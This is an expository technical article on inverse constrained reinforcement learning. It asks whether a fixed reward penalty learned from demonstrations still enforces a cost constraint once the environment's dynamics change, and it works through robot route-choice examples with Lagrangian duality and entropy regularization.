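# Inferred Constraints and Fixed Reward Penalties under Changed Dynamics

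## Constraints, penalties and learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations is the branch of machine learning in which a program observes an expert doing a task and tries to infer what the expert was pursuing or avoiding, so that another agent can do the same task, possibly somewhere else. The observations often fit more than one explanation. For example, a warehouse robot might carry boxes from a dock to a shelf, always taking a longer route to avoid a strip of wet floor on the direct one. The robot may be obeying a rule against slipping, or there may be no rule and each slip takes enough points off its score that the detour scores better.

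Suppose the direct route earns 10 points, the detour earns 8, and a robot that crosses the strip slips half the time. Under the rule, the robot goes around because crossing risks a slip. Under a penalty of 5 points per slip, crossing earns 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points on average, less than the detour, so the robot also goes around. Nobody watching the robot in this warehouse could tell which of the two it was following. The choice between them starts to matter when someone applies what they learned here to a second warehouse with a drier or wetter floor.

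### Rewards, costs and budgets

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states (where the robot is, and whether it is upright), actions, and dynamics $P(s'|s,a)$, the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the expected discounted total

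$$J_r(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Most authors leave $P$ out of this notation. It stays in here because $P$ is what will change.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, separate from the reward, and a budget $d$. The agent then has to solve

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,P)\le d,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected discounted total of cost. In the warehouse, let the cost be 1 in the slipped state and 0 everywhere else. Ignoring discounting, $J_c$ is then the expected number of slips per trip. The penalty account has no budget in it. The agent maximises $J_r - wJ_c$, where $w$ is the penalty weight, 5 in the example above. (The classical bridge between the two problems is the Lagrangian, which moves the constraint into the objective with a multiplier in front.)

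Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a constraint hard when the budget is zero and soft when it is above zero. If costs cannot be negative and their expected total is zero, then the total is zero on every run, except for events of probability zero, so a hard constraint bans any behaviour that incurs a cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a hard constraint slightly more broadly, as one whose budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory incurs, and note that earlier work commonly sets that lowest cost to zero.

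A soft constraint is much weaker. If the robot has a budget of 0.1 slips per trip on average, it may cross the strip on one trip in five, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Its average earnings rise from 8 to 8.4. A trip with a slip incurs a cost of 1, ten times the budget, but the policy still satisfies the constraint. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard CMDP constraint gives no guarantee about individual runs, and that experimenters can only estimate the expected cost, by averaging over a finite number of runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the same gap with a run-time check that compares the cost of each proposed action with a threshold computed from the remaining budget and time.

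*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) contrasts the expected-cost constraint with two other definitions of safety. Pointwise safety requires every step to satisfy the limit. A chance constraint requires the agent to stay inside the safe states for the whole run with probability at least $1-\delta$. A robot that leaves the safe states on one run in ten satisfies a chance constraint with $\delta = 0.1$ but fails pointwise safety.

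The robot with a budget of 0.1 also has to choose its route at random, with weighted odds, because always crossing would exceed the budget and always going around would leave it unused. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), an explainer on CMDPs, proves that this guarantee fails once a constraint is added, since the best deterministic policy can then be far worse than the best randomized one.

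### Counting visits

The effect of the dynamics is easiest to see through the occupancy measure, a table of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the entries of the table sum to 1. Suppose the robot steps onto the strip at time 0, is in the slipped state at time 1 with probability 0.5, and is upright again at time 2. With $\gamma=0.9$, the slipped state gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.045.

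Reward and cost are both linear in this table:

$$(1-\gamma)J_r=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r(s,a),\qquad (1-\gamma)J_c=\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

Each entry in the table has a fixed reward and a fixed cost, and the totals are sums of these values multiplied by the corresponding frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP becomes a linear program, for which efficient algorithms exist. Restricting attention to memoryless policies loses nothing. The 2020 explainer shows that for any policy, including one that depends on the past, the memoryless policy that picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\rho(s,a)/\rho(s)$ has the same table, where $\rho(s)$ is the sum of $\rho(s,a)$ over actions.

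The dynamics appear in neither price list. They determine which tables are possible, through one balance equation per state:

$$\sum_a\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}\rho(s',a')\,P(s|s',a').$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. In the equation, the time spent in a state comes from runs that start there and from transitions from other states. If the chance of slipping falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the same decision to cross gives the slipped state a weight of 0.009 instead of 0.045. The penalty for each slip is unchanged, but the robot slips less often when it crosses.

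### Working backwards from behaviour

So far, the reward and constraint have been given and the policy derived from them. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that makes it optimal, or nearly so. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 what function a given control law optimises, and to Ng and Russell, who posed the question for MDPs in 2000. The main difficulty is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Much of the later work adds assumptions to narrow the choice. A popular one, due to Ziebart and colleagues in 2008, is that the expert takes each route with a probability that grows exponentially with its reward, so good but imperfect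 routes also appear, though less often than the best ones.

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) usually takes the reward as known and infers the cost function. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many combinations of reward and constraint can fit the same demonstrations, so ICRL methods fix the reward and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. In the warehouse, an observer who did not know that the direct route earns more would see nothing to explain. Once the observer knows the rewards, they can see that the robot gives up 2 points on every trip, and a ban on slipping explains why. Adding a ban on some distant corner of the building would fit the data just as well but explain nothing more, so it is left out of the smallest set.

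Even when the reward is known, the same constraint can be written in more than one way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) treats both the cost function and the threshold as part of the unknown constraint, and doubling every cost along with the threshold leaves the constraint unchanged. If the threshold is zero, the size of the cost does not matter, because, as Anwar and colleagues remark, any positive number marks a forbidden step equally well. Changing the size of a penalty, however, can change behavior. In the warehouse, a weight of 5 per slip produces the detour but a weight of 3 does not, because 10 − 1.5 = 8.5 is more than the detour's 8.

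Scobee and Sastry gave constraint inference its probabilistic form. Their method looks for the added ban that would make the demonstrations most likely. Banning a route shifts its probability to the remaining routes, so the likelihood rises most when the ban removes high-reward routes that the expert never took. Maximizing likelihood alone would therefore favour banning everything the expert was not seen to do. To avoid this, the method adds one small ban at a time and stops when another barely improves the fit. On the recorded paths of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, it found the obstacle but also inferred three spurious bans. In a simulated grid, it missed a real ban on one diagonal move because the agents would hardly ever have made that move even without the ban.

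Anwar and colleagues extended the approach to continuous states and actions, using a neural network in place of the list of bans. Their cartoon example has two bridges, with a lion on the lower one. The simulator contains no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge, which is shorter. The expert takes the upper one, and the learner infers that the lower bridge is off limits, but not why. The procedure alternates between training a policy under the current constraint and raising the cost where that policy goes and the expert does not. The target is a hard constraint, but training uses a very small positive budget because the network never outputs a cost of exactly zero, so a zero budget would rule out every policy.

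*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction between IRL, which learns rewards in unconstrained settings, and constraint learning, which infers the limit under which experts maximise a known reward. Other researchers have asked whether this distinction is needed, or whether ordinary IRL could learn a correction to the known reward instead.

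### Rewards that differ without changing behaviour

One kind of ambiguity in learned rewards needs its own explanation, because it is harmless in the environment where the learning took place and can do damage elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied how to add guidance to a reward without altering which policies are best. Their answer, potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and adds the discounted change in potential to each step:

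$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), shows why the difference matters. An agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent does best by moving back and forth forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 per place towards the goal, a step forward still adds 3 but a step back subtracts 3. The round trip then loses 2 points, as it would with no bonus.

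Every potential gives a different reward with the same optimal policies, so demonstrations of optimal behaviour cannot single out the original. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve optimal policies. Shaping preserves them under any dynamics as long as the formula uses the actual next state $s'$, but many learned rewards depend only on the state and action. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that shaping in such a reward incorporates the old dynamics, and that it is no longer guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies when the dynamics change.

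The wet strip example shows how. Suppose there is no rule about slipping and no true penalty. Give the slipped state a potential of −10 and every other state 0, and ignore discounting. Slipping then subtracts 10 from the reward, and getting up adds 10. A reward that depends only on states and actions has to assign the average effect of slipping before the outcome is known. It gives −5 for stepping onto a strip where half the crossings end in a slip, and +10 for getting up. These cancel at the old slip rate, since −5 + 0.5 × 10 = 0, but at a slip rate of 0.1 they leave −5 + 0.1 × 10 = −4. Crossing is still worth 10 points but now appears to be worth 6, so the robot mistakenly takes the 8-point detour.

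### Changed dynamics and changed rewards

A penalty can also fail because the reward around it changes. In the best-known illustration, from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the shortest path to a goal passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the second shortest avoids that state and earns 9. The expert takes the second path. A ban on the state would explain this choice, and so would a penalty slightly above 1, such as 1.5, which lowers the shortest path's reward to 8.5. If the second path's reward then drops to 8, an agent under the ban still avoids the state, but an agent with the penalty goes through it because 8.5 is more than 8. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of a penalty depends on both the reward and the dynamics. Their example shows only the dependence on reward, because the paths and transition probabilities stay the same.

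The source environment, where the expert gave the demonstrations, and the target environment, where someone reuses what was learned, differ only in their transition probabilities, $P$ and $P'$. They share the same states, actions, discount factor, starting distribution, reward $r$, cost function $c$ and budget $d$, which isolates the effect of the dynamics. In the second warehouse, the direct route still earns 10, the detour still earns 8, a slip still counts as 1 and the budget for slips is the same, but the floor is drier or wetter. The question is whether a policy that maximises $J_r(\pi,P')-wJ_c(\pi,P')$, with the weight $w$ carried over from the source, also maximises $J_r(\pi,P')$ subject to $J_c(\pi,P')\le d$.

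## When a reward penalty can replace a constraint

It helps to know whether any penalty weight works in the environment where the demonstrations took place before asking whether one still works after the dynamics change. For a hard constraint, some finite weight usually works, and so does every larger one. For a soft constraint, even the best weight often leaves the agent indifferent between policies that obey the constraint and policies that break it, so something else in the objective has to determine which it chooses. The dynamics $P$ stay fixed until the next section, so we omit them from the notation here.

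### The price of budget

With a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$, the Lagrangian of the constrained problem is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

A policy loses $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the budget and gains $\lambda$ for each unit of budget it leaves unused. The term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so maximising $L$ over policies means maximising $J_r-\lambda J_c$, which is the penalty problem with weight $w=\lambda$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the multiplier as a learned penalty coefficient in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

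Write $V(d)$ for the highest reward that any policy can earn within the budget $d$, and $g(\lambda)$ for the maximum of $L(\pi,\lambda)$ over all policies. A policy that obeys the constraint has $J_c\le d$, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. It follows that $g(\lambda)\ge V(d)$ for every $\lambda$. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that makes this upper bound as low as possible, and a solution $\lambda^*$ is an optimal multiplier. Strong duality means that the lowest bound is exact:

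$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,g(\lambda)=V(d).$$

Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the linear program for a CMDP and its dual have no duality gap under appropriate conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved strong duality for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. With a cost budget, Slater's condition requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget.

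Their proof uses the occupancy measure. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets gives the occupancy measure of some policy. Because reward and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, that policy earns the average reward at the average cost. The best reward for the average budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so $V$ is a concave function of the budget.

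The multiplier is the slope of this function. Under strong duality, no policy has a Lagrangian above $V(d)$ at $\lambda^*$. Applying this to the best policy for some other budget $d'$ gives

$$V(d')\le V(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d).$$

Where $V$ is smooth, $\lambda^*$ is therefore the reward gained per unit of extra budget. If the best policy without the constraint already stays under the budget, extra budget adds no reward and $\lambda^*$ is zero.

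The argument works only with a single transition law, because a policy has a different table under each law. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) contains an example in which a transition probability can lie anywhere in a range and the constraint must hold in the worst case. Strong duality fails in this example, but it holds when the range is narrowed to a single value.

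### A tie at the right weight

The rest of the argument uses an invented example that resembles the warehouse but has a lower reward for the detour. The shortcut gives a reward of 10 and incurs a cost of 1 with probability $p$. The detour gives a reward of 6 and incurs no cost. The budget is 0.1, each trip involves one decision, and there is no discounting. For now, $p=0.5$.

A robot that takes the shortcut with probability $q$ earns an average reward of $6+4q$ and incurs an expected cost of $0.5q$. The budget of 0.1 limits $q to 0.2$, so the best policy takes the shortcut on one trip in five and earns 6.8. Raising the budget to 0.11 would allow $q=0.22$ and a reward of 6.88. That is 0.08 more reward for 0.01 more budget, so the optimal multiplier is 8. It equals the shortcut's extra reward divided by its expected cost, 4/0.5. The dual problem gives the same answer. The Lagrangian is $10-0.4\lambda$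 for a robot that always takes the shortcut and $6+0.1\lambda$ for one that never does. The larger of the two is lowest at $\lambda=8$, where both equal 6.8.

Now remove the constraint and charge the robot 8 per unit of cost. Its penalised reward is

$$6+4q-8\times 0.5q=6,$$

whatever $q$ is. The 20% mixture is optimal, but so is taking the shortcut every time, at five times the budget. Other weights break the tie in the wrong way. At a weight of 7.9 the shortcut is worth 6.05, so the robot always takes it. At 8.1 the shortcut is worth 5.95, so the robot never takes it and gives up the 0.8 points that the budget would have allowed. No weight singles out the 20% mixture.

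The budget also cannot be inferred from the weight. In this example $V(d)$ is a straight line from 6 at a budget of zero to 10 at a budget of 0.5, so the multiplier is 8 for every budget in between. The best policy takes the shortcut on 20% of trips when the budget is 0.1 and on 80% when it is 0.4, and someone who knew only the multiplier could not tell how often to take it. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Safe Value Functions* with a two-action example. The best policy there under a risk budget of 0.01 takes the risky action with probability 0.1. This policy maximises the penalised return only when the penalty is 10, and at that penalty every other policy does too. They conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks where some risk is acceptable.

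Ties of this kind are common because a constrained problem often needs a randomised policy. The penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has an optimal deterministic policy, and at the optimal multiplier that policy must score exactly as well as the randomised one. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* adds that an ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, and that this no longer holds under a soft constraint. Suppose half of the robot's trips begin past the fork, where only a cost-free route remains. Those trips use none of the budget, so the robot may take the shortcut on 40% of the other trips instead of 20%. The optimal choice at the fork has changed, although the rewards and costs there are the same and the penalty weight is still 8.

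*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves among three places. From the middle it must go left or right, and from either side it can stay or return to the middle. It has to spend at least a third of its time on each side and as much of the remaining time as possible in the middle. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

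Suppose someone tries to produce this behaviour with a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and a bonus for each step on a side. The weights are bonuses rather than penalties because the constraints here are minimums. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time in the middle, which leaves too little time for the sides. If one bonus is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent goes to that side and stays there. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the coin flip.

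In 2019, Paternain and colleagues described the constrained problem and its dual as equivalent. Their 2021 paper limits the sense in which this is true: the two problems have the same optimal value, and every constrained optimum also maximises the penalised reward at the optimal multiplier, but many other policies may maximise it as well. This matters for learning from demonstrations because ICRL methods commonly train their policies through the Lagrangian, as Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They infer from the 2019 theorem that the unconstrained objective gives the optimal policy, but for a soft constraint this requires more than strong duality.

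Algorithms can still meet a soft constraint by raising the multiplier when cost exceeds the budget and lowering it when cost falls short. In the shortcut example, a robot whose multiplier is just below 8 always takes the shortcut and exceeds the budget by 0.4. This raises the multiplier above 8, where the robot always takes the detour and stays under the budget by 0.1. Each increase is four times as large as each decrease, so over time the robot takes the shortcut in about one round out of five, which keeps its average cost at the budget. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a process satisfies the constraints in the long run with probability one, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. When they ran it on the three places, the policy on one side switched abruptly between always leaving and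 always staying. Neither policy solves the problem alone, but the time spent there averaged one third.

Stooke and colleagues found that this back-and-forth causes many violations during training, and they reduced it by making the multiplier also respond to how fast the cost is changing. But this damping cannot make a fixed weight sufficient in the shortcut example. Fixing the weight at the last multiplier, which is close to 8, removes the alternation that kept the robot within its budget.

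### Breaking the tie

Subtracting a regulariser $f(\rho)$, a function of the occupancy measure, from the agent's reward can remove the tie. If $f$ is strictly convex, its value at the average of two different occupancy measures is strictly less than the average of its values at the two. Two different occupancy measures therefore cannot both be optimal, since their average would do better than either.

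The usual choice is negative entropy multiplied by a temperature $\beta$, which rewards the agent for spreading probability over its actions. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability that grows exponentially with its value. Ziebart makes a similar assumption when modeling an imperfect expert.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove the equivalence that strong duality alone does not give. Let $\mathcal M$ be the set of all tables that the dynamics allow and $\mathcal F$ the part of it that satisfies the constraint. Their Proposition 3.4 states that if Slater's condition holds and $f$ is strictly convex, then some $\lambda^*\ge 0$ gives

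$$\arg\max_{\rho\in\mathcal F}\;\big[r\cdot\rho-f(\rho)\big]\;=\;\arg\max_{\rho\in\mathcal M}\;\big[(r-\lambda^*c)\cdot\rho-f(\rho)\big],$$

where the dot stands for a sum over states and actions. The proof has two steps. By strong duality, the constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$. By strict convexity, the Lagrangian has only one maximiser, so the two must be the same. Without strict convexity the second step fails, and all that remains is an inclusion: the left-hand set lies inside the right-hand one.

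Their appendix shows that the inclusion can be strict. In its example, an agent with one state and two actions earns 0 for the first action and 1 for the second, and may take the second at most three quarters of the time. The only constrained optimum takes it three quarters of the time. The optimal multiplier is 1, which lowers the second action's reward to 0, the same as the first's. Every policy is then optimal, including those that break the limit. The primal and dual values are both 3/4 (the paper prints 1/2, but its formula gives 3/4).

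Adding entropy to the shortcut example shows the regulariser at work. At temperature $\beta$ and weight $w$, the robot takes the shortcut with probability

$$q=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big((0.5w-4)/\beta\big)}.$$

Setting $q=0.2$ and solving for the weight gives $w=8+2\beta\ln 4$, which is about 10.8 at a temperature of 1. A robot with that weight has a single optimal policy, which takes the shortcut on exactly 20% of its trips. The weight is above 8 because it also has to offset the entropy term, which favours using both routes equally.

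At low temperatures the equivalence is exact but very sensitive to errors in the penalty weight. With $\beta=0.1$ the correct weight is about 8.3. A weight 10% too low raises the shortcut's share from 20% to 94% and the expected cost from 0.1 to 0.47. At a temperature of 1, the same 10% error raises the share only to 30% and the cost to 0.15. A learned weight always contains some error, so a nearly deterministic agent can far exceed a soft budget even in the environment where the weight was learned.

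The proposition also concerns one transition law and one budget. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn that the modified reward $r-\lambda^*c$ need not work for others. (Whether IRL would recover this particular reward from demonstrations is a separate question, taken up later.)

### When the budget is zero

With a hard constraint, the penalty no longer has to produce a mixture. Set the budget in the shortcut example to zero and drop the entropy term. The best policy is now to take the detour every time and earn 6. A robot with a penalty does the same whenever the shortcut is worth less than the detour:

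$$10-pw<6,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w>\frac{4}{p}.$$

At $p=0.5$ the exactness threshold is 8. The two routes tie when the penalty is exactly 8. With any larger penalty, the robot always takes the detour and earns 6 points, the most the constraint allows. Every number from 8 upwards is an optimal multiplier for this problem, and the threshold is the smallest of them.

The same reasoning covers any problem with finitely many states and actions and nonnegative costs, provided that some policy has zero cost. Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a cost below zero. But the problem is a linear program with an optimal solution, so strong duality still holds and a finite optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$ exists. If a policy has a positive expected cost, its penalised reward at any weight $w > \lambda^*$ is strictly lower than at $\lambda^*$, where it is at most $V(0)$. The best policy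 with zero cost earns $V(0)$ at any weight. So every policy that is optimal at weight $w$ has zero cost and is also optimal for the constrained problem.

If there are infinitely many actions, the threshold can be infinite. Suppose a robot chooses a speed $x$ between 0 and 1, earns $x$, and crashes with probability $x^2$. With a penalty of $w$ per crash, it maximises $x-wx^2$, so for any weight of at least 0.5 it picks $x=1/(2w)$. A weight of 10 gives a speed of 0.05 and a crash probability of 0.0025. Larger weights slow the robot further, but no finite weight stops it, because the reward per unit of risk is $1/x$, which grows without limit as the speed approaches zero.

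Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite threshold exists for a broad class of deterministic systems, including continuous ones. A system can be doomed to fail long before it does, like a robot that has already driven off a ledge. The penalty arrives only at failure, and by then discounting has shrunk it. They assume that a doomed system fails within some maximum number of steps $T$, so their bound on the required penalty contains the factor $1/\gamma^{T}$. If failure can take 20 steps, this factor is about 8 for $\gamma=0.9$ and about 27,000 for $\gamma=0.6$. When one doomed state follows another, they advise penalising the earlier one.

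The penalty needed also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, with a discount factor of 0.6. When it earned 1 point for resting at the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When it earned the point for being near the target height at any speed, it could collect reward on the way to a crash, and the penalty had to reach 111. When the reward instead discouraged high speed and thrust, the penalty had to reach 136.

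The smallest sufficient penalty is preferable. A very large one is safe in theory, but Massiani and colleagues warn that in practice it can make exploration poor and the numerical problem ill-conditioned. If random disturbances give every policy some risk of failure, no policy can satisfy a hard constraint, so no penalty can enforce one. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues suggest a limit on risk, which brings back the ties that arise with a soft constraint.

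### Hard constraints with entropy

Entropy makes the penalty exact for a soft constraint but keeps it from being exact for a hard one. The formula for the shortcut probability gives a positive $q$ at every finite weight. At a temperature of 1, the probability is about 0.25% with a weight of 20 and about one in nine million with a weight of 40. An agent rewarded for entropy always gains by giving a tiny probability to an unused action, because the slope of entropy is infinite at zero and the penalty's slope is finite.

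This does not contradict Proposition 3.4, because the proposition assumes Slater's condition, which a zero budget violates. The problem also does not arise with every strictly convex regulariser. If $f$ is half the sum of the squared action probabilities, its slope at zero is finite, and any weight of 10 or more keeps the robot off the shortcut entirely. Entropy also works if the budget is small but positive, like the one Anwar and colleagues use in training. In the shortcut example, a budget of 0.0005 allows a shortcut probability of 0.1%, which a weight of about 21.8 achieves at a temperature of 1.

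*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies the general case of combining entropy with failure penalties, for finite systems with deterministic dynamics. No finite penalty reproduces the hard constraint exactly, but for any tolerance, any sufficiently large penalty keeps the probability of each unsafe action within that tolerance, and the policy's choices among safe actions nearly match those of the constrained policy. The required penalty rises with the temperature, so violations eventually return if the temperature rises while the penalty weight stays fixed. At a temperature of 2, keeping the shortcut probability at 0.1% takes a weight of about 35.6.

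An agent can avoid the remaining risk by always taking the action its trained policy rates most probable. Massiani and colleagues show that this deterministic policy is exactly safe above a finite penalty. It can also tolerate one kind of change in the dynamics. They trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without disturbances, then tested each setting for 100 episodes with random noise added to the actions. Agents trained at higher temperatures withstood more noise, because maximising entropy steers them towards states where many safe actions remain and away from unsafe ones. These agents also performed worse on the task. The pendulum leaned less far towards its target, and at high temperatures some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

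## Why the right penalty weight changes with the dynamics

In the shortcut example, the source environment had a slip probability of $p=0.5$ and an optimal multiplier of 8. Suppose a designer keeps 8 as the penalty weight and moves the robot to a building with a different floor, so that only $p$ changes. The rewards of 10 and 6, the cost of 1 per slip and the budget of 0.1 stay the same. Such changes are common in robotics. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) lists friction, mass distribution and terrain among the properties that often change between episodes without the robot observing them.

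### A safer shortcut and a weight that is too small

On a drier floor with $p=0.2$, the robot can take the shortcut on half of its trips and stay within the budget, since 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It then earns 8 points per trip on average. Another 0.01 of budget would allow five more shortcuts in every hundred trips and add 0.2 points per trip, so the optimal multiplier is 0.2 / 0.01 = 20. At the old weight of 8, the shortcut is worth 10 − 8 × 0.2 = 8.4 and the detour is worth 6. The robot therefore always takes the shortcut, and its expected cost is 0.2, twice the budget.

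On a wetter floor with $p=0.8$, the budget allows one shortcut in eight trips, for an average reward of 6.5, and the optimal multiplier is 5. At a weight of 8, the shortcut is worth only 3.6, so the robot never takes it, earns 6 and leaves the whole budget unused.

Below $p=0.1$, a robot that always takes the shortcut stays under the budget, so the constraint no longer binds and the optimal multiplier is 0. A weight of 8 still produces the right behavior, because the shortcut is worth more than 9 after the penalty and the robot takes it.

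| Slip probability | Optimal multiplier | Best share of shortcuts within the budget | Share of shortcuts at weight 8 | Expected cost at weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 50% | 100% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20% | any (tie) | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0 |

A safer floor needs a larger penalty per slip, though it is easy to guess the opposite. The penalty applies only when the robot slips, so on the drier floor the average penalty for a crossing falls from 4 points to 1.6, while the shortcut still earns 4 points more than the detour. The budget leads to the same conclusion. One unit of budget allows $1/p$ shortcuts, which is two at $p=0.5$ and five at $p=0.2$. Each shortcut earns 4 extra points, so the robot gains more reward per unit of budget when the shortcut is safer, and the penalty must be higher to keep it within the budget.

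A robot that kept its old policy instead of its old weight would err the other way. Taking the shortcut on 20% of trips gives an expected cost of 0.04 on the drier floor and 0.16 on the wetter one. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) bound this kind of error in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. When one transition law replaces another, a fixed policy's expected cost rises by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two laws, averaged over the states and actions the policy visits. No similar bound holds for a fixed weight, because the robot picks a new policy for the new floor and its choice can change abruptly. After a change of one percentage point, to $p=0.49$, the shortcut is worth 6.08, slightly more than the detour, so the robot always takes it and its expected cost is nearly five times the budget.

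### The same test with entropy

That jump starts from the tie at weight 8, which entropy at a temperature of 1 removes. The source multiplier is then about 10.8. For any slip probability $p$ and weight $w$, the share of trips on which the robot takes the shortcut is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+\exp(pw-4)}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and the old weight of 10.8, the robot takes the shortcut on 86% of trips, at an expected cost of about 0.17. The right weight there is 20, which makes the two routes equally attractive and splits the trips evenly. With $p=0.8$, the old weight cuts the shortcut's share to about 1%, although the budget allows 12.5%, and the right weight is about 7.4. As before, the old weight is too low in the first case and too high in the second, so the tie did not cause the errors.

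*A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves that, with entropy regularization, the optimal policy varies continuously with the multiplier. In the example, it also varies continuously with $p$. At $p=0.49$, the cost is 0.107 with entropy regularization and 0.49 without it. The violation is largest around $p=0.3$, where the old weight gives about twice the allowed cost.

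Setting the expected cost equal to the budget and solving for the weight gives

$$\lambda^*(p)=\frac{4+\ln(10p-1)}{p}$$

for any $p$ above about 0.102. As the floor gets drier, the multiplier climbs from 10.8 to a peak of about 22 near $p=0.145$ and then falls to zero. Without entropy, it climbs to 40 as $p$ approaches 0.1 and drops to zero in one step.

### When the detour gets worse

A weight can also become too small even if the shortcut stays as slippery as before. Suppose the detour passes through a door that was always open in the source environment, and the robot earns its 6 points when it delivers the box on the far side. In the target environment the door is shut half of the time, and the robot then earns nothing. The reward function is the same, but the detour is now worth 3 points on average, so the shortcut's advantage grows from 4 points to 7. At $p=0.5$ the optimal multiplier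 is 7/0.5 = 14. With the old weight of 8, the shortcut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 after the penalty and the detour is worth 3, so the robot always takes the shortcut and incurs five times the budget.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) reports a related pattern in simulated robots. In domains where the agent attained a high value, it needed a larger fixed penalty to meet the constraint. In domains with lower values, the same penalty coefficients often led to severely suboptimal behaviour. The robots had different bodies, so the domains differed in more than the reward gap.

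A little risk on the detour has a similar effect. If the detour leads to a slip with probability 0.05 and the shortcut with probability 0.5, both routes lose something to the penalty, and at weight 8 the detour is worth 5.6 against the shortcut's 6. The robot switches to the shortcut because its alternative has become slightly less safe. With two routes and a budget that lies between their expected costs, the optimal multiplier is

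$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{difference in expected reward}}{\text{difference in expected cost}},$$

here 4/0.45, or about 8.9. The dynamics enter both the numerator and the denominator.

### One slope for each environment

The same holds for any CMDP. The previous section wrote $V(d)$ for the best reward within a budget $d$. With the dynamics put back in, this becomes $V(d,P)$, and wherever the function is smooth,

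$$\lambda^*(P)=\frac{\partial V(d,P)}{\partial d}.$$

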